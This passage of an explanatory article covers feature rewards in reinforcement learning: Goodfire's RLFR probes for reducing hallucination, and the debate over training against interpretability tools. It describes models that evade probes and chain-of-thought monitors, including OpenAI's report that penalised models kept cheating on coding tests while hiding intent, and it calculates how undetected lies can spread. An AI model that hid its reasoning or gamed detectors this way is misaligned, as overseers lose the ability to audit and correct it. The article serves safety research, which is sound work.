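# Using Internal Model Features as Rewards in Reinforcement Learning

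## Reinforcement learning, graders and the features inside a model

A feature reward is a training signal for a language model that comes from the model's own internal state. As the model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers that carry information the text may not show, such as whether a claim the model has just made is likely to be false. A small classifier can turn this information into a score, which reinforcement learning can use as its reward. The main example is Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR), a method from the company Goodfire. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026) used it to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Researchers disagree about whether anyone should train models this way. Feature rewards take little compute and give feedback on behaviour that otherwise takes a lot of work to check,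 but they also put training pressure on a tool that safety researchers want to keep for monitoring models.

### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, determine those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It receives a prompt and samples an output, called a rollout. A scoring procedure gives the rollout a number, the reward, and an algorithm changes the weights to make high-reward rollouts more likely. The updated policy then produces new rollouts, and the cycle repeats.

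Most of these algorithms are policy-gradient methods. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, builds them all on one expression:

change in weights ∝ A × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability the policy gives to output y after prompt x, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the weights to make y more likely. A is the advantage, which measures how much better y scored than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero. Without a baseline, if all the rewards were positive, training would push up the probability of every rollout, including the bad ones. A common baseline is the mean reward of several rollouts from the same prompt.

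Suppose the policy answers one question four times, and a detector estimates the probability that each answer is factual at 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.4, +0.1, −0.2 and −0.3. The update makes the first two answers more likely, especially the first, and the last two less likely, especially the last. Because advantages are relative to the group, a 0.9 answer can also become less likely. If the scores had been 0.9, 0.95, 0.95 and 1.0, its advantage would have been −0.05. If all four scores had been identical, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the group. Prasad and colleagues discard such groups. Some algorithms also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of its group, which Lambert points out gives extra weight to prompts whose answers barely differ in reward.

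Strong optimisation of a reward can wreck a model's writing. Lambert's examples include repeated text, sudden changes of language and strings of special characters. The usual brake is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy drifts away from a reference model, typically a copy from before reinforcement learning began:

adjusted reward = r − β × [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

The average of the bracket over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, and β sets the strength of the penalty. RLFR uses a β of 0.02. At that value, the penalty takes about 0.014 off the reward for an output that is twice as likely under the policy as under the reference model. For an output that is a million times as likely, it takes off about 0.28, which cancels most of the +0.4 in the example.

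### What is easy to reward, and what is not

Mathematics and code suit this procedure because a program can do the scoring. Lambert gives the example of asking for the sum of all primes below 20. A few lines of code extract the final answer from the response and compare it with 77. For a function that should return Fibonacci numbers, unit tests run the function and check, for example, that the tenth value is 55. The reward is 1 if the check succeeds and 0 otherwise, and the check takes almost no compute.

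No such check exists for a request to explain opportunity cost. Prasad and colleagues call a behaviour open-ended when a query has many satisfactory answers and there is no easy automatic way to check whether an output is one of them. An output can also succeed in part. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) separates whether a response is valid, whether it completes the task and how well it presents the result. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, cite an estimate that 56.4% of real use of language models involves open-ended generation. A factual claim is either true or false, but somebody has to look it up, and the long answers that Prasad and colleagues collected contained about 65 checkable claims each.

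Developers therefore use substitutes for a checking program, the oldest of which is human judgement. Lambert puts the price of one human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. Reinforcement learning needs many new labels because each change to the policy produces new outputs to grade. Each weight update in RLFR uses 32,768 scored outputs, which would cost about $33,000 at a dollar each, and the training run had 360 updates.

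A reward model lets developers use a limited set of human labels to grade any number of outputs. It is usually a language model with an added output that produces one number, trained on pairs of responses in which a person preferred one. In the standard version, the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the model's scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. But, as Prasad and colleagues explain, a large network can fit a limited set of comparisons in many different ways. Its scores may be wrong for outputs unlike those in the data, and reinforcement learning tends to find such outputs.

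The third substitute is a judge, a language model that grades outputs in text, often against a written list of criteria (a rubric). Lambert puts the cost of a label from a strong model at under a cent, though a judge that searches the web to verify claims costs far more. Judges are inconsistent and tend to favour their own writing. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier but less biased than labels from a model. For reinforcement learning, the bias is probably worse than the noise, since random errors average out over many rollouts and a systematic error pushes the policy the same way every time. Judges also have trouble telling good answers apart. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) notes that many satisfactory responses receive the same maximum score, and equal scores mean zero advantage.

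Motwani and colleagues ran into these problems when they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write short fiction for a judge with a fixed rubric. The training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the trained model's win rate against the original, as judged by a stronger model, levelled off early at around 55–65%.

### Activations, features and probes

A feature reward replaces or supplements these graders with a measurement taken inside a model. Language models consist of stacked layers, and each layer represents every token as a vector of numbers, called activations. The detector in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reads 5,120 of these numbers per token. A feature is a pattern in the activations that tracks a concept. Prasad and colleagues argue that we should expect features for abstract concepts because a model trained to predict text does better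 if it represents the hidden factors the text depends on, and one of these may be whether a claim is true.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a feature from activations. The simplest kind is the linear probe:

p = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

The aᵢ are the activations. Training on labelled examples sets the weights wᵢ and the constant b, and p is the estimated probability that the concept is present. For example, if two activations of 1.0 and 0.5 have weights of 2 and −1, and b is −0.5, the sum is 1.0 and p is about 0.73.

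Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained probes of this kind on Gemma-3-1B, a small open model. They had the model respond to toxic comments, averaged its activations over the tokens of each response and used an existing text classifier to label the responses as toxic or not. Each probe needed only 500 examples. They fitted a probe at every layer and kept layer 20, where probes separated the two classes best. A probe that separates the classes shows that the information is present in the activations. To show that the model also uses it, researchers have to alter the feature and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

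Averaging over tokens can obscure a small error, because one false date in a long answer contributes little to the mean. An attention probe learns to score each token's relevance, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and classifies the weighted average of the activations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie et al., 2025) compares this design with simpler ones that take the mean, the maximum or the last token's score. The cyber-misuse detector has a more elaborate design that carries information forward through the conversation, but it still has only about 350,000 adjustable parameters.

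Sparse autoencoders find features without starting from a named concept. They are networks that learn to rebuild each activation vector using only a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a direction and try to say what it stands for. A probe can also take the activity of these directions as input.

### How good is a probe?

The experiments repeatedly use AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe for false claims scores two false claims at 0.8 and 0.4, and three true claims at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The false claim scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one false and one true claim, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

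Calibration is how closely a probe's probabilities match how often it is right. If a probe gives 100 claims a score of 0.7 and about 70 of them turn out to be false, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 40 are false, it is overconfident. AUC does not measure calibration. Halving every score in the example above would ruin the calibration but leave the AUC at 5/6.

When a probe's scores are used as rewards, their sizes matter as well as their order. Suppose a badly calibrated probe had scored the four answers 0.99, 0.60, 0.58 and 0.57 instead of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The ranking would be the same, but the mean would rise from 0.5 to 0.685. The advantage of the answer at 0.60 would then drop from +0.1 to −0.085, and training would make that answer less likely instead of more likely.

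### When the measure becomes the target

Both measures describe how a probe performs on the data its makers tested it on. The probe may perform differently once a model is trained against it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general warning about this. Lambert quotes the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." He distinguishes the resulting over-optimisation from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples. An over-optimised policy gets better at earning the reward on new prompts as well as old ones, but the reward no longer matches what its designers wanted.

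Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues that showed the gap. They split a set of human preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one model as the reward and the other only as a test. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. Researchers who train against probes similarly keep one detector out of training and use it to check the trained model.

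A policy games the detector when it raises a probe's score without improving the behaviour the probe was meant to measure. It might do this through its wording, if some phrase raises the score whether or not the claim is true, or through its activations. *Drop the Act* (2026) considers the second risk for a probe that detects reasoning written for show. The policy could keep writing such reasoning while its activations shift to the other side of the probe's decision boundary. One check is to run the original probe on the trained model's outputs and compare its scores with labels obtained by a different method. If the probe no longer separates good outputs from bad, evasion is a likely explanation.

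### Monitoring, steering and reward

How much Goodhart's law matters depends on how people use a probe. In monitoring, the probe reads a model's activations while the model is in use, without changing its weights, and flags conversations that look like, for example, preparation for a cyberattack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces how probes, originally a research tool for finding out what information a network holds, came to be used as monitors. They suit this role because they reuse activations that the model has already computed, while a judge has to process the whole text again.

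Steering changes a model's activations as it generates text. Researchers add a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations, which can make the output more truthful or shift its tone. The effect lasts only as long as they keep adding it, and the weights do not change.

The probe's score goes into the advantage, as in the four-answer example. Because reward changes the model's weights, the altered behaviour remains after the developer removes the probe. In RLFR, the score enters the update as a plain number, so no gradient passes through the probe. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) lists methods that took rewards from inside a model before Goodfire's did, including one that guides reinforcement learning with a score the model produces at its last token.

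Using one probe for more than one of these purposes can create a conflict. If a monitor never influences training, training does not reward the policy for evading it. Once the monitor's score becomes a reward, every update favours outputs that score well, whatever the reason, and can also change the activations that the monitor reads.

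## The case for rewarding internal features

Supporters of feature rewards think the information inside a model is too useful to leave out of training, even at some risk to monitoring. Most of their case comes from Goodfire. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, set out the company's wider programme in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* in February 2026. He and Dan Balsam, the chief technology officer, defended it the following month in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

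### Knowledge that models do not use

The case starts with evidence that a model's activations can be a better guide to whether its answer is correct than its text is. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on four small models to predict whether each model's answer was correct. The probes worked best on the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, a probe at that point reached an AUC of 0.85 for Mistral-7b-instruct, compared with at most 0.74 from asking the model whether its answer was true.

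They then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This made little difference on questions that the model usually got right, but accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions where the model mostly gave a wrong answer or switched between a right and a wrong one.

This supports the basic premise of feature rewards, but only for probes used on data similar to their training data. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one skill, such as recalling facts, and tested it on another, such as judging the sentiment of a review, it rarely beat a simple score based on the model's output probabilities.

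Prasad and colleagues suggest three reasons why a model might not use the information it contains. The model may not be confident that the task calls for facts, since people also ask it for fiction. (McGrath adds in the interview that people often make things up in the internet text that models learn from.) Later training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers because checking them was too expensive. Or the parts of the network that check a fact may come before the parts that write it and have only weak connections to the output. Orgad and colleagues suggest a related reason, which is that training a model to predict likely text can lead it to produce that text even when it is false.

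Nobody has shown which explanation is right, and the answer affects how much a reward can help. If the model has learned to bluff, a reward that discourages bluffing is probably enough. Weak internal connections would be harder to fix, because training would have to strengthen them.

### Paying for the grading once

In RLFR, probes flag claims in the policy's answer that are probably false. For each flagged claim, the policy writes an intervention, a short passage that maintains, corrects or retracts the claim. Separate reward probes score the corrections and retractions by reading the activations of a frozen copy, which is a copy of the starting model whose weights never change.

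To train the reward probes, Goodfire collects a large batch of grades once and has the probes learn to predict them, instead of having a fact-checker grade every rollout. Prasad and colleagues call this amortising the cost. The grader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, assessed attempts by the starting model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, to repair its own false claims. Goodfire trained the reward probes on 489,260 graded corrections, in which the model offers a replacement, and 138,498 graded retractions, in which it only withdraws the claim.

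Suppose a grade costs c and a probe score costs s. A developer needs N grades to train the probe and M scores during reinforcement learning. The probe saves money if

N × c + M × s < M × c

When s is close to zero, this means M has to be larger than N. RLFR used about 628,000 grades and 11.8 million scores, nearly 19 times as many. Goodfire's estimate that a probe reward is about 90 times cheaper than a Gemini grade leaves out the cost of the initial grades and of having Gemini check nearly five million claims for the probes that find false claims. However, developers can reuse all these labels in later training runs.

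The argument depends on the probe staying accurate as the policy changes. The correction probe was trained on the starting model's attempts, of which only 14.7% succeeded. Reinforcement learning should produce many more successful corrections, perhaps in a style absent from the probe's training data. If developers need fresh grades to keep the probe accurate, N grows and the saving shrinks.

McGrath also thinks a probe gives the policy more information than a single pass or fail for a long answer would, because each intervention is short and gets its own score on a continuous scale. He suggests that this made learning easier, which in turn did less damage to the model's other abilities.

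### Why a small probe might learn a better rule

Suppose the corrections labelled successful tend to be long and full of dates. A large reward model could learn to recognise true corrections, or long ones with dates, or some complicated mixture, and all of these rules might fit the labels equally well. A probe can learn fewer rules, because it can only combine features the model already has. If one of those features tracks whether a claim is true, the probe should also need fewer examples to find it. Prasad and colleagues therefore expect a probe to generalise better than a large reward model trained on limited data.

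But a smaller set of possible rules may not include the right one. Length and confident tone are features too, and a small probe may detect them as easily as truth. The argument is strongest when, of all the concepts that fit the labels, the one developers care about is the easiest to detect.

RLFR is a weak test of this because it used so many labels. Wehner and Fritz trained each of their toxicity probes on 500 examples, while Goodfire trained its two reward probes on more than 600,000 in total. The probes could also be simpler. The correction probe has about 2,000 times as many weights as a linear probe on the same layer, though this is still a tiny fraction of Gemma's 12 billion. A direct test would compare the probes with a conventional reward model trained on the same labels. Prasad and colleagues instead compared their method with a prompted judge and with fine-tuning on the labelled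 examples.

Probes and reward models are also more alike than the argument implies. A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a forum post that defends this line of research, points out that a reward model is basically a probe on a network's final layer. Developers usually train the rest of the reward model as well, so any advantage of the probe would come from not training the network underneath it.

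### When the model or the grader is wrong

Prasad and colleagues interpret a probe's score as the model's belief. They reason that if the probe is well calibrated, rewarding the model for claims it believes will make it more truthful.

Calibration holds on average, but it does not help with confident mistakes. If a calibrated probe gives 100 claims a 95% chance of being true, about five of them are false, and all 100 earn the same high reward. The reward can even favor a false claim over a true one. Suppose the policy proposes two dates for a treaty, and the probe, reading a frozen copy of the model, scores the wrong date 0.9 and the right one 0.2. Subtracting the mean of 0.55 gives advantages of +0.35 and −0.35, so training makes the wrong date more likely.

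Orgad and colleagues sorted trivia questions by the pattern of the model's 30 answers and trained probes to recognise each pattern. The AUC was 0.84–0.90 for questions that drew many different answers, but only 0.59–0.67 for those where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. This suggests that consistent errors are harder to detect from the activations, although recognising a type of error is a different task from telling true answers from false ones. The answer-picking experiment is more encouraging because some of its largest gains came on questions that the model mostly got wrong, but the right answer had to be among the 30 samples. Reinforcement learning has the same limitation, because it can only reinforce outputs that the policy produces. However, a model with low confidence in a claim can still retract it without producing the right answer.

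It is also unclear whose belief the probe measures, or whether it measures belief at all. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025), the source of the question set that RLFR uses, found that a probe trained on one model can detect hallucinations in text that another model wrote. The probe may use what the model reading the text knows, or signs in the text such as suspiciously precise details. Both are useful for grading, but neither is the belief of the model that wrote the text. In RLFR, too, the frozen copy reads text that the policy wrote.

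The grader's errors matter too. Obeso and colleagues measured the errors of a similar labelling system, which used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search. A human checker agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. When the researchers planted errors in passages, the system caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the details left unchanged.

If a grader made mistakes at those rates and at random, a probe that learned its labels perfectly would give a claim with true probability p of being false a score of

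0.158 + 0.648p

The range of scores would narrow, but their order would stay the same. Every advantage would shrink by about a third, and none would change sign. Systematic mistakes matter more, as they do with judges. If the grader often marks true but obscure claims as unsupported because it finds little about them online, the probe learns to give such claims low scores and the policy learns to avoid them. Checking the probe's calibration against the same grader's labels would not reveal the problem.

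Prasad and colleagues had Gemini verify each claim twice and kept the verdict only if both runs agreed. This removes many random mistakes, but not those that Gemini makes every time. They also checked more than 500 examples by hand but reported no error rate, and their final evaluation relied on the same grader.

### Acting for the right reasons

Some supporters want to reward properties of a model that can't be graded from its outputs. For example, two models might both decline to cheat on a task, one because the instructions forbid it and the other because it has noticed that it is being tested. If their outputs are identical, a grader that sees only outputs has to give them the same reward. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* suggests that a model's internals may make such differences much easier to specify. The post also argues that all training puts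 pressure on some proxy for good behaviour, and that there seems to be no fundamental reason to allow this for outputs and forbid it for internals.

The argument is sound if the activations of the two models differ in a way that a probe can read. Training such a probe would be hard because Gemini cannot look up a model's motive on the web, as it can a date. Researchers would have to construct cases where they know the motive, then hope that the probe also works where they do not. The post's author supports the research but does not yet trust any existing lie detector for models.

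Even with a perfect probe, RLFR could not reward the policy for having good reasons for what it writes. The frozen copy receives only the text as input, so identical texts produce identical activations and rewards, even if the policy's own activations differed when it wrote them. To reward reasons, developers would have to read the policy's own activations and give up the frozen copy, which is Goodfire's main protection against the policy gaming the detector.

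### Intentional design

McGrath sees RLFR as an early step towards what he calls intentional design, the use of interpretability (the study of what happens inside models) to control what a model learns. Developers currently train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data and try again. Goodfire wants to see what a model is about to learn from each example and intervene during training.

The essay's illustration is a text in which a model does basic arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's arithmetic, but also teaches it to talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, McGrath uses features from a sparse autoencoder. He gives each feature i a score:

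scoreᵢ = average over tokens of aᵢ × (dᵢ · g)

Here aᵢ is the feature's activity at a token, dᵢ is its direction, and g is the gradient, which measures how changing the activations at that point would affect the training objective. The size of the score measures how strongly training on the text would strengthen or weaken the feature. The features this text strengthens include those for pirate speech, as well as those for encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So", which have little to do with arithmetic.

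McGrath says that deleting the pirate direction d from the gradient g, by replacing g with g − (g · d)d where d has length 1, does not stop the model from learning pirate speech. Training on the text still favours pirate speech, and many parts of the network can produce it, so the model learns it through other parts. He calls this approach fighting gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, and thinks successful methods have to change what training favours.

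His example of such a method is inoculation prompting. Suppose a model can cheat to earn reward during training. If its prompt forbids cheating, each successful cheat also teaches it to ignore instructions. Cheating isn't disobedient when the prompt permits it, so the model is less likely to become disobedient in general.

Goodfire argues that RLFR follows the same principle. In the interview, McGrath says that if developers send gradients through a probe attached to the policy, the activations move to where the probe no longer detects them. In RLFR, the policy can raise its score only by writing different text. Goodfire is betting that the policy will learn to write good corrections more easily than text that fools the frozen copy.

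The principle does not show in advance that this approach will work, and other rewards could make success more or less likely. In the interview, Balsam suggests that models may hallucinate partly because of pressure to give the user an answer. McGrath adds that human raters like confident answers and cannot always check them. A full training run might include a competing reward for pleasing raters. RLFR did not, and McGrath said that adding one would be a good experiment.

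### What the proponents concede

McGrath said in the interview that, given what researchers currently understand, developers should not use the method to train the most advanced models. He would first want to know that people could still audit a model's internals at least as well as before. He suggested testing this with serious auditing games, in which one team hides a flaw in a model and another looks for it. Balsam advised against using these techniques to make models less deceptive and said there may be some purposes for which nobody should ever use them. For now, he prefers problems like hallucination, where the stakes are low and researchers can measure the results carefully.

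In the essay, McGrath proposes training with some interpretability tools and testing with others, but similarly cautions that all such solutions are hypothetical and would need extensive testing before anyone used them near a frontier training run.

These statements describe present conditions, and Goodfire has not committed itself for the future. In a forum discussion, *themanxloiner's shortform*, McGrath said that leading AI companies were unlikely to become customers, but he declined when a critic asked him to rule them out. He explained that Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools and perhaps some techniques that bring modest improvements, such as reducing hallucinations.

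## The case for keeping internal features out of training

McGrath's cautions concern what researchers understand today, but many critics want a lasting rule under which developers study a model's internals to find problems but never train on what they find. They fear that training on internals will teach a model to look safe when examined with the tools that would otherwise have revealed its problems.

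### The Most Forbidden Technique

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, named the rule in 2025 when he called training an AI with interpretability techniques "the Most Forbidden Technique". Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes his reasoning, which distinguishes a model's final output, the method that produced it, and the technique people use to analyse that method. He allows training only on the output. Developers use the analysis to detect misbehaviour, and he expects a model trained on it to obscure its thinking until the analysis no longer works.

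Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made the same point in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He reasoned that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly reduces those thoughts and partly makes them harder to detect.

The best-known evidence comes from chains of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* describes using a language model to read this reasoning and catch cheating, for example on coding tests. When the researchers penalised the models for "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent.

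Mowshowitz's rule also covers activations, since a probe monitors activations much as a chain-of-thought monitor checks written reasoning. But the evidence from written reasoning does not necessarily apply to activations. Reinforcement learning can directly make incriminating words less likely because the policy samples its chain of thought token by token, whereas it does not sample its activations. Two networks can write exactly the same text while representing a feature along different directions, and a reward that enters the update as a plain number does not directly push the policy from one representation to the other. The activations can still shift as a side effect, because the same weights determine both the text and the activations.

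Whether RLFR breaks the rule is also debatable. Its probe reads the frozen copy rather than the policy, so in that respect it is an ordinary grader of outputs. A critic could object that the policy and the frozen copy began as the same network, so text that gets past a probe on one may get past a similar probe on the other.

### Is a reward model already a probe?

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* in February 2026, partly in response to criticism of Goodfire. One commenter predicted that a model would quickly learn to think in ways that did not trigger a probe used in training. The commenter also expected reinforcement learning to do more damage than sending gradients through the probe, because gradients would probably defeat only that probe, while a policy that found its own way around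 it might evade others too.

The reply was that developers have already trained models against something very similar, since a standard reward model is in effect a linear probe on the last layer, without the sigmoid. It suggested that "nothing really bad happened to interpretability" as a result.

This is a good answer to the claim that every reward computed from activations must ruin interpretability, but it is less reassuring about probes for honesty or deception. A reward model predicts which response people will prefer, and auditors do not rely on that prediction to find hidden faults. Reward models also become less reliable when a model is trained against them, as in the experiment by Bai and colleagues. If the same happened to a deception probe, developers would lose a safety check as well as a useful reward.

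### Internals as a test set

Nanda thinks the strongest concern is that training on internals would spoil them as a test set, a check that training doesn't use. Goodfire acknowledges the same tension and traces the plan to keep internals out of training to *The Urgency of Interpretability* by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

Training rewards outputs that look good to a grader, so good-looking outputs are weak evidence that a model is sound, and developers need to check something else. If they have trained only on outputs, they can read the chain of thought. If they have trained on that too, they can still examine the activations, which produce both. But if they also train on the activations, they have nothing earlier in the process to examine. Once a probe of the activations stops finding bad behaviour, training may have fixed the model or may have hidden the problem from the probe,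 and the probe gives the same result in both cases.

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Let q be the chance that a model is faulty before anyone checks it, d the chance that a probe flags a faulty model, and f the chance that it flags a sound one. After a clean result, the chance that the model is faulty is

q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − f)]

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being faulty, and a probe flags 95% of faulty models and 5% of sound ones. If the probe doesn't flag the model, the chance of a fault falls to about 1.3%. But if training has lowered the probe's detection rate to 5%, it flags faulty and sound models equally often, and the chance stays at 20%. An auditor who thinks the probe is equally likely to be intact or broken in this way should put the chance at about 12%, and would need another test to find out whether the probe still works.

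This also answers Nanda's complaint that critics hold training on internals to a stricter standard than training on outputs. As a commenter on his post replied, developers who train on outputs still have a held-out detector, which they may lose if they train on internals.

"May" matters because "internals" covers many things. Someone replied to that commenter that non-linear probes might work where linear ones fail, and that probes for one concept might still work after training against probes for another. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, might still work even if every probe failed. McGrath's proposal to train with some tools and test with others relies on the same hope. He would save the most expensive tools for a thorough examination before release. But he points out that the most successful tools so far share an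 assumption about how models represent information. If training made that assumption false, several apparently independent tests could fail together.

Nanda, who trusts no existing lie detector, also doubts that interpretability currently provides much of a test set to protect. He considers Anthropic's use of it in published model assessments experimental and thinks no important decision depends on it. This makes losing the check less harmful today, but critics want to preserve it for later, more dangerous models. However, training one model on its internals does not damage the internals of a model trained separately, so developers who notice the problem can leave the reward out of the next training run. The greater danger is that they don't notice and keep building on a method that only appears to work.

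### How evasion could spread without a gradient

Goodfire's main defence is that RLFR sends no gradient through the probe. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, explains why this might help but may not be enough. In an ordinary language model, he argues, reward changes the same network that the interpretability tool reads, so training can undermine the tool. He thinks a reward signal in the human brain, by contrast, can read beliefs without directly rewriting them. He supports research on AI systems with that separation, but calls the straightforward use of interpretability in training language models "almost definitely a very bad idea".

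Byrnes later added the qualification that training can reinforce undetected deception even when reward cannot alter what the detector reads. A system might be able to deceive in one way that sets off a probe and in another that does not. No gradient creates the undetected kind, but if it happens by chance and gets a high reward, the system will repeat it. Training can also lead to it in steps, if a partly successful evasion gets slightly more reward than an obvious lie.

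Even a rare evasion of this kind can appear in training. If one answer in 10,000 were a lie that the probe missed, a batch the size of RLFR's would contain about three such lies. Whether they become more common depends on what else earns reward.

Suppose a policy starts with 90% honest answers, 9.99% lies that the probe catches and 0.01% lies that it misses. The probe scores honest answers and missed lies at 0.9, and the lies it catches at 0.2. In the idealised case where training continues until the reward and the KL penalty balance, the final probability of each answer is proportional to

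starting probability × e^(r/β)

With RLFR's β of 0.02, the lies that the probe detects almost disappear. The lies it misses get the same reward as honest answers, so there is still one missed lie for every 9,000 honest answers.

A second reward might favour lying, perhaps because raters like confident answers. If every lie receives an extra 0.1, the odds of a missed lie relative to an honest answer rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and missed lies make up about 1.6% of all answers. If the bonus is 0.2, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and missed lies make up about 71%. In all three cases, the probe flags almost no answers.

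Real training usually stops well before this balance, and RLFR had no competing reward of this kind. But the calculation suggests why OpenAI's result was so discouraging. Cheating on the coding tasks was still rewarded, so a model that cheated without revealing its intent could get more reward than one that did not cheat. A developer might create similar conditions by adding a feature reward to a full training run that also rewards completing tasks and pleasing users.

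*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* describes a slower version of the process, by analogy with natural selection. Training against a detector removes the bad behaviours it catches, further capability training produces new ones, and training against the detector again removes those it can catch. After many rounds, the remaining behaviours are the hardest to detect. The post argues that the technique is acceptable if developers use it only once and do no capability training afterwards.

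Critics have made a related objection to Goodfire's wider plan to choose which parts of a gradient a model learns from. Satya Benson asked in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026) whether this would avoid the usual problem with training on interpretability. A commenter, JBlack, answered that it would only if developers could correctly interpret every part. Since they cannot, the training pressure moves into the parts they do not understand. This is a serious problem for a method based on sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations only approximately and leave an unlabelled remainder. The objection applies less directly to RLFR, which does not edit gradients.

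Another commenter, khafra, compared Goodfire's plan to a clever design for a perpetual motion machine, but admitted that this was not a strong argument. A more useful objection from khafra was that Goodfire's essay describes no technique for limiting how strongly training optimizes for an imperfect target. RLFR has one such limit, its KL penalty, but the calculation above shows that a weak penalty may do little when evasion increases the reward.

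### The burden of proof

Researchers who would use feature rewards carefully could still make it easier for others to use them carelessly. A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* expects AI companies to adopt any method that clearly improves a product unless someone has already shown that it makes models hide their problems. Companies would not first have to show that a held-out detector still works. The commenter calls this "a completely unreasonable and inverted burden of proof".

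A reward that seems to stop a model from cheating in training would be worrying because the company would see the benefit at once in its evaluations, while damage to its detectors could go unnoticed unless someone checked with a tool that training had not affected. Commercial pressure would therefore favour adopting the reward even if everyone involved was honest.

The commenter cites chain of thought as a precedent. According to the commenter, Anthropic originally trained against it, and OpenAI had to write a paper to establish that doing so could lead models to hide their reasoning. The commenter adds that OpenAI still uses deliberative alignment, a method it hasn't shown to avoid this problem.

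A commenter replying in the same discussion argues that outsiders could easily demonstrate hidden reasoning in activations, even if Goodfire never checked, but concedes that this might not persuade companies to stop. Critics would have to show either that the method had failed at its job or that the tool it broke was important. That was easier for chains of thought, which anyone can read. For internals, the commenter can name only one important use so far, detecting misuse. This concession helps the critics' case, because companies may not value a detector enough to protect it until after they have damaged it.

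Nanda is not very worried, mainly because he expects AI companies to avoid using internals in training. It would mean changing highly optimised software, and he thinks they would do that only for major gains. Other participants pointed out that feature rewards are among the easiest methods to add, since a developer can run the finished text through a model again, apply the probe and add its score to the reward. One estimated that the work would take a few days at most, and a participant defending Nanda's view revised the difficulty from "very annoying" to "fairly annoying". Methods that send gradients through a probe or change activations during training are harder to add.

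Much of the February criticism was about Goodfire's business. One commenter could not see how investors expected more than $1.2 billion in future profits unless the company helped to train frontier models. A reply argued that a leading AI company would probably pay no more than $25 million for the technique, since it could work out the details itself. That is a reason to doubt that Goodfire will make its money by selling the technique, but it also means that other companies could adopt it without Goodfire. Once a published experiment shows that a feature reward improves a product, any large developer can copy the method and ignore any conditions the original researchers would have imposed.

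In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four organisations that would independently evaluate OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring systems. This auditing role does not involve training, but it gives Goodfire a direct interest in keeping models readable.

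## The case for using them under conditions

Several researchers would allow some training on internals, depending on how the training uses the detector and what other checks remain afterwards. They reject both Mowshowitz's ban and the view that developers may use feature rewards wherever they help.

### An empirical question

Nanda argues that all training optimises some proxy. If so, whether internals are a worse proxy than outputs depends on facts that nobody has established yet. In the discussion under *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he compares this with the question about chains of thought. A chain of thought and a final answer are both text from a model, and it took experiments to show that training on them has different effects. He wants researchers to find out whether a developer who trains against a frozen probe could fit a new one to the finished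 model, and how much harder a probe is to break when no gradient passes through it.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a forum post from April 2026, accepts this starting point and asks which imperfect measures of good behaviour developers should train on and which they should save for evaluation. Critics would save every measure of a model's internals for evaluation. The post tentatively favours training on some measures, perhaps many, if they are strong and differ from one another.

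### The path of least resistance

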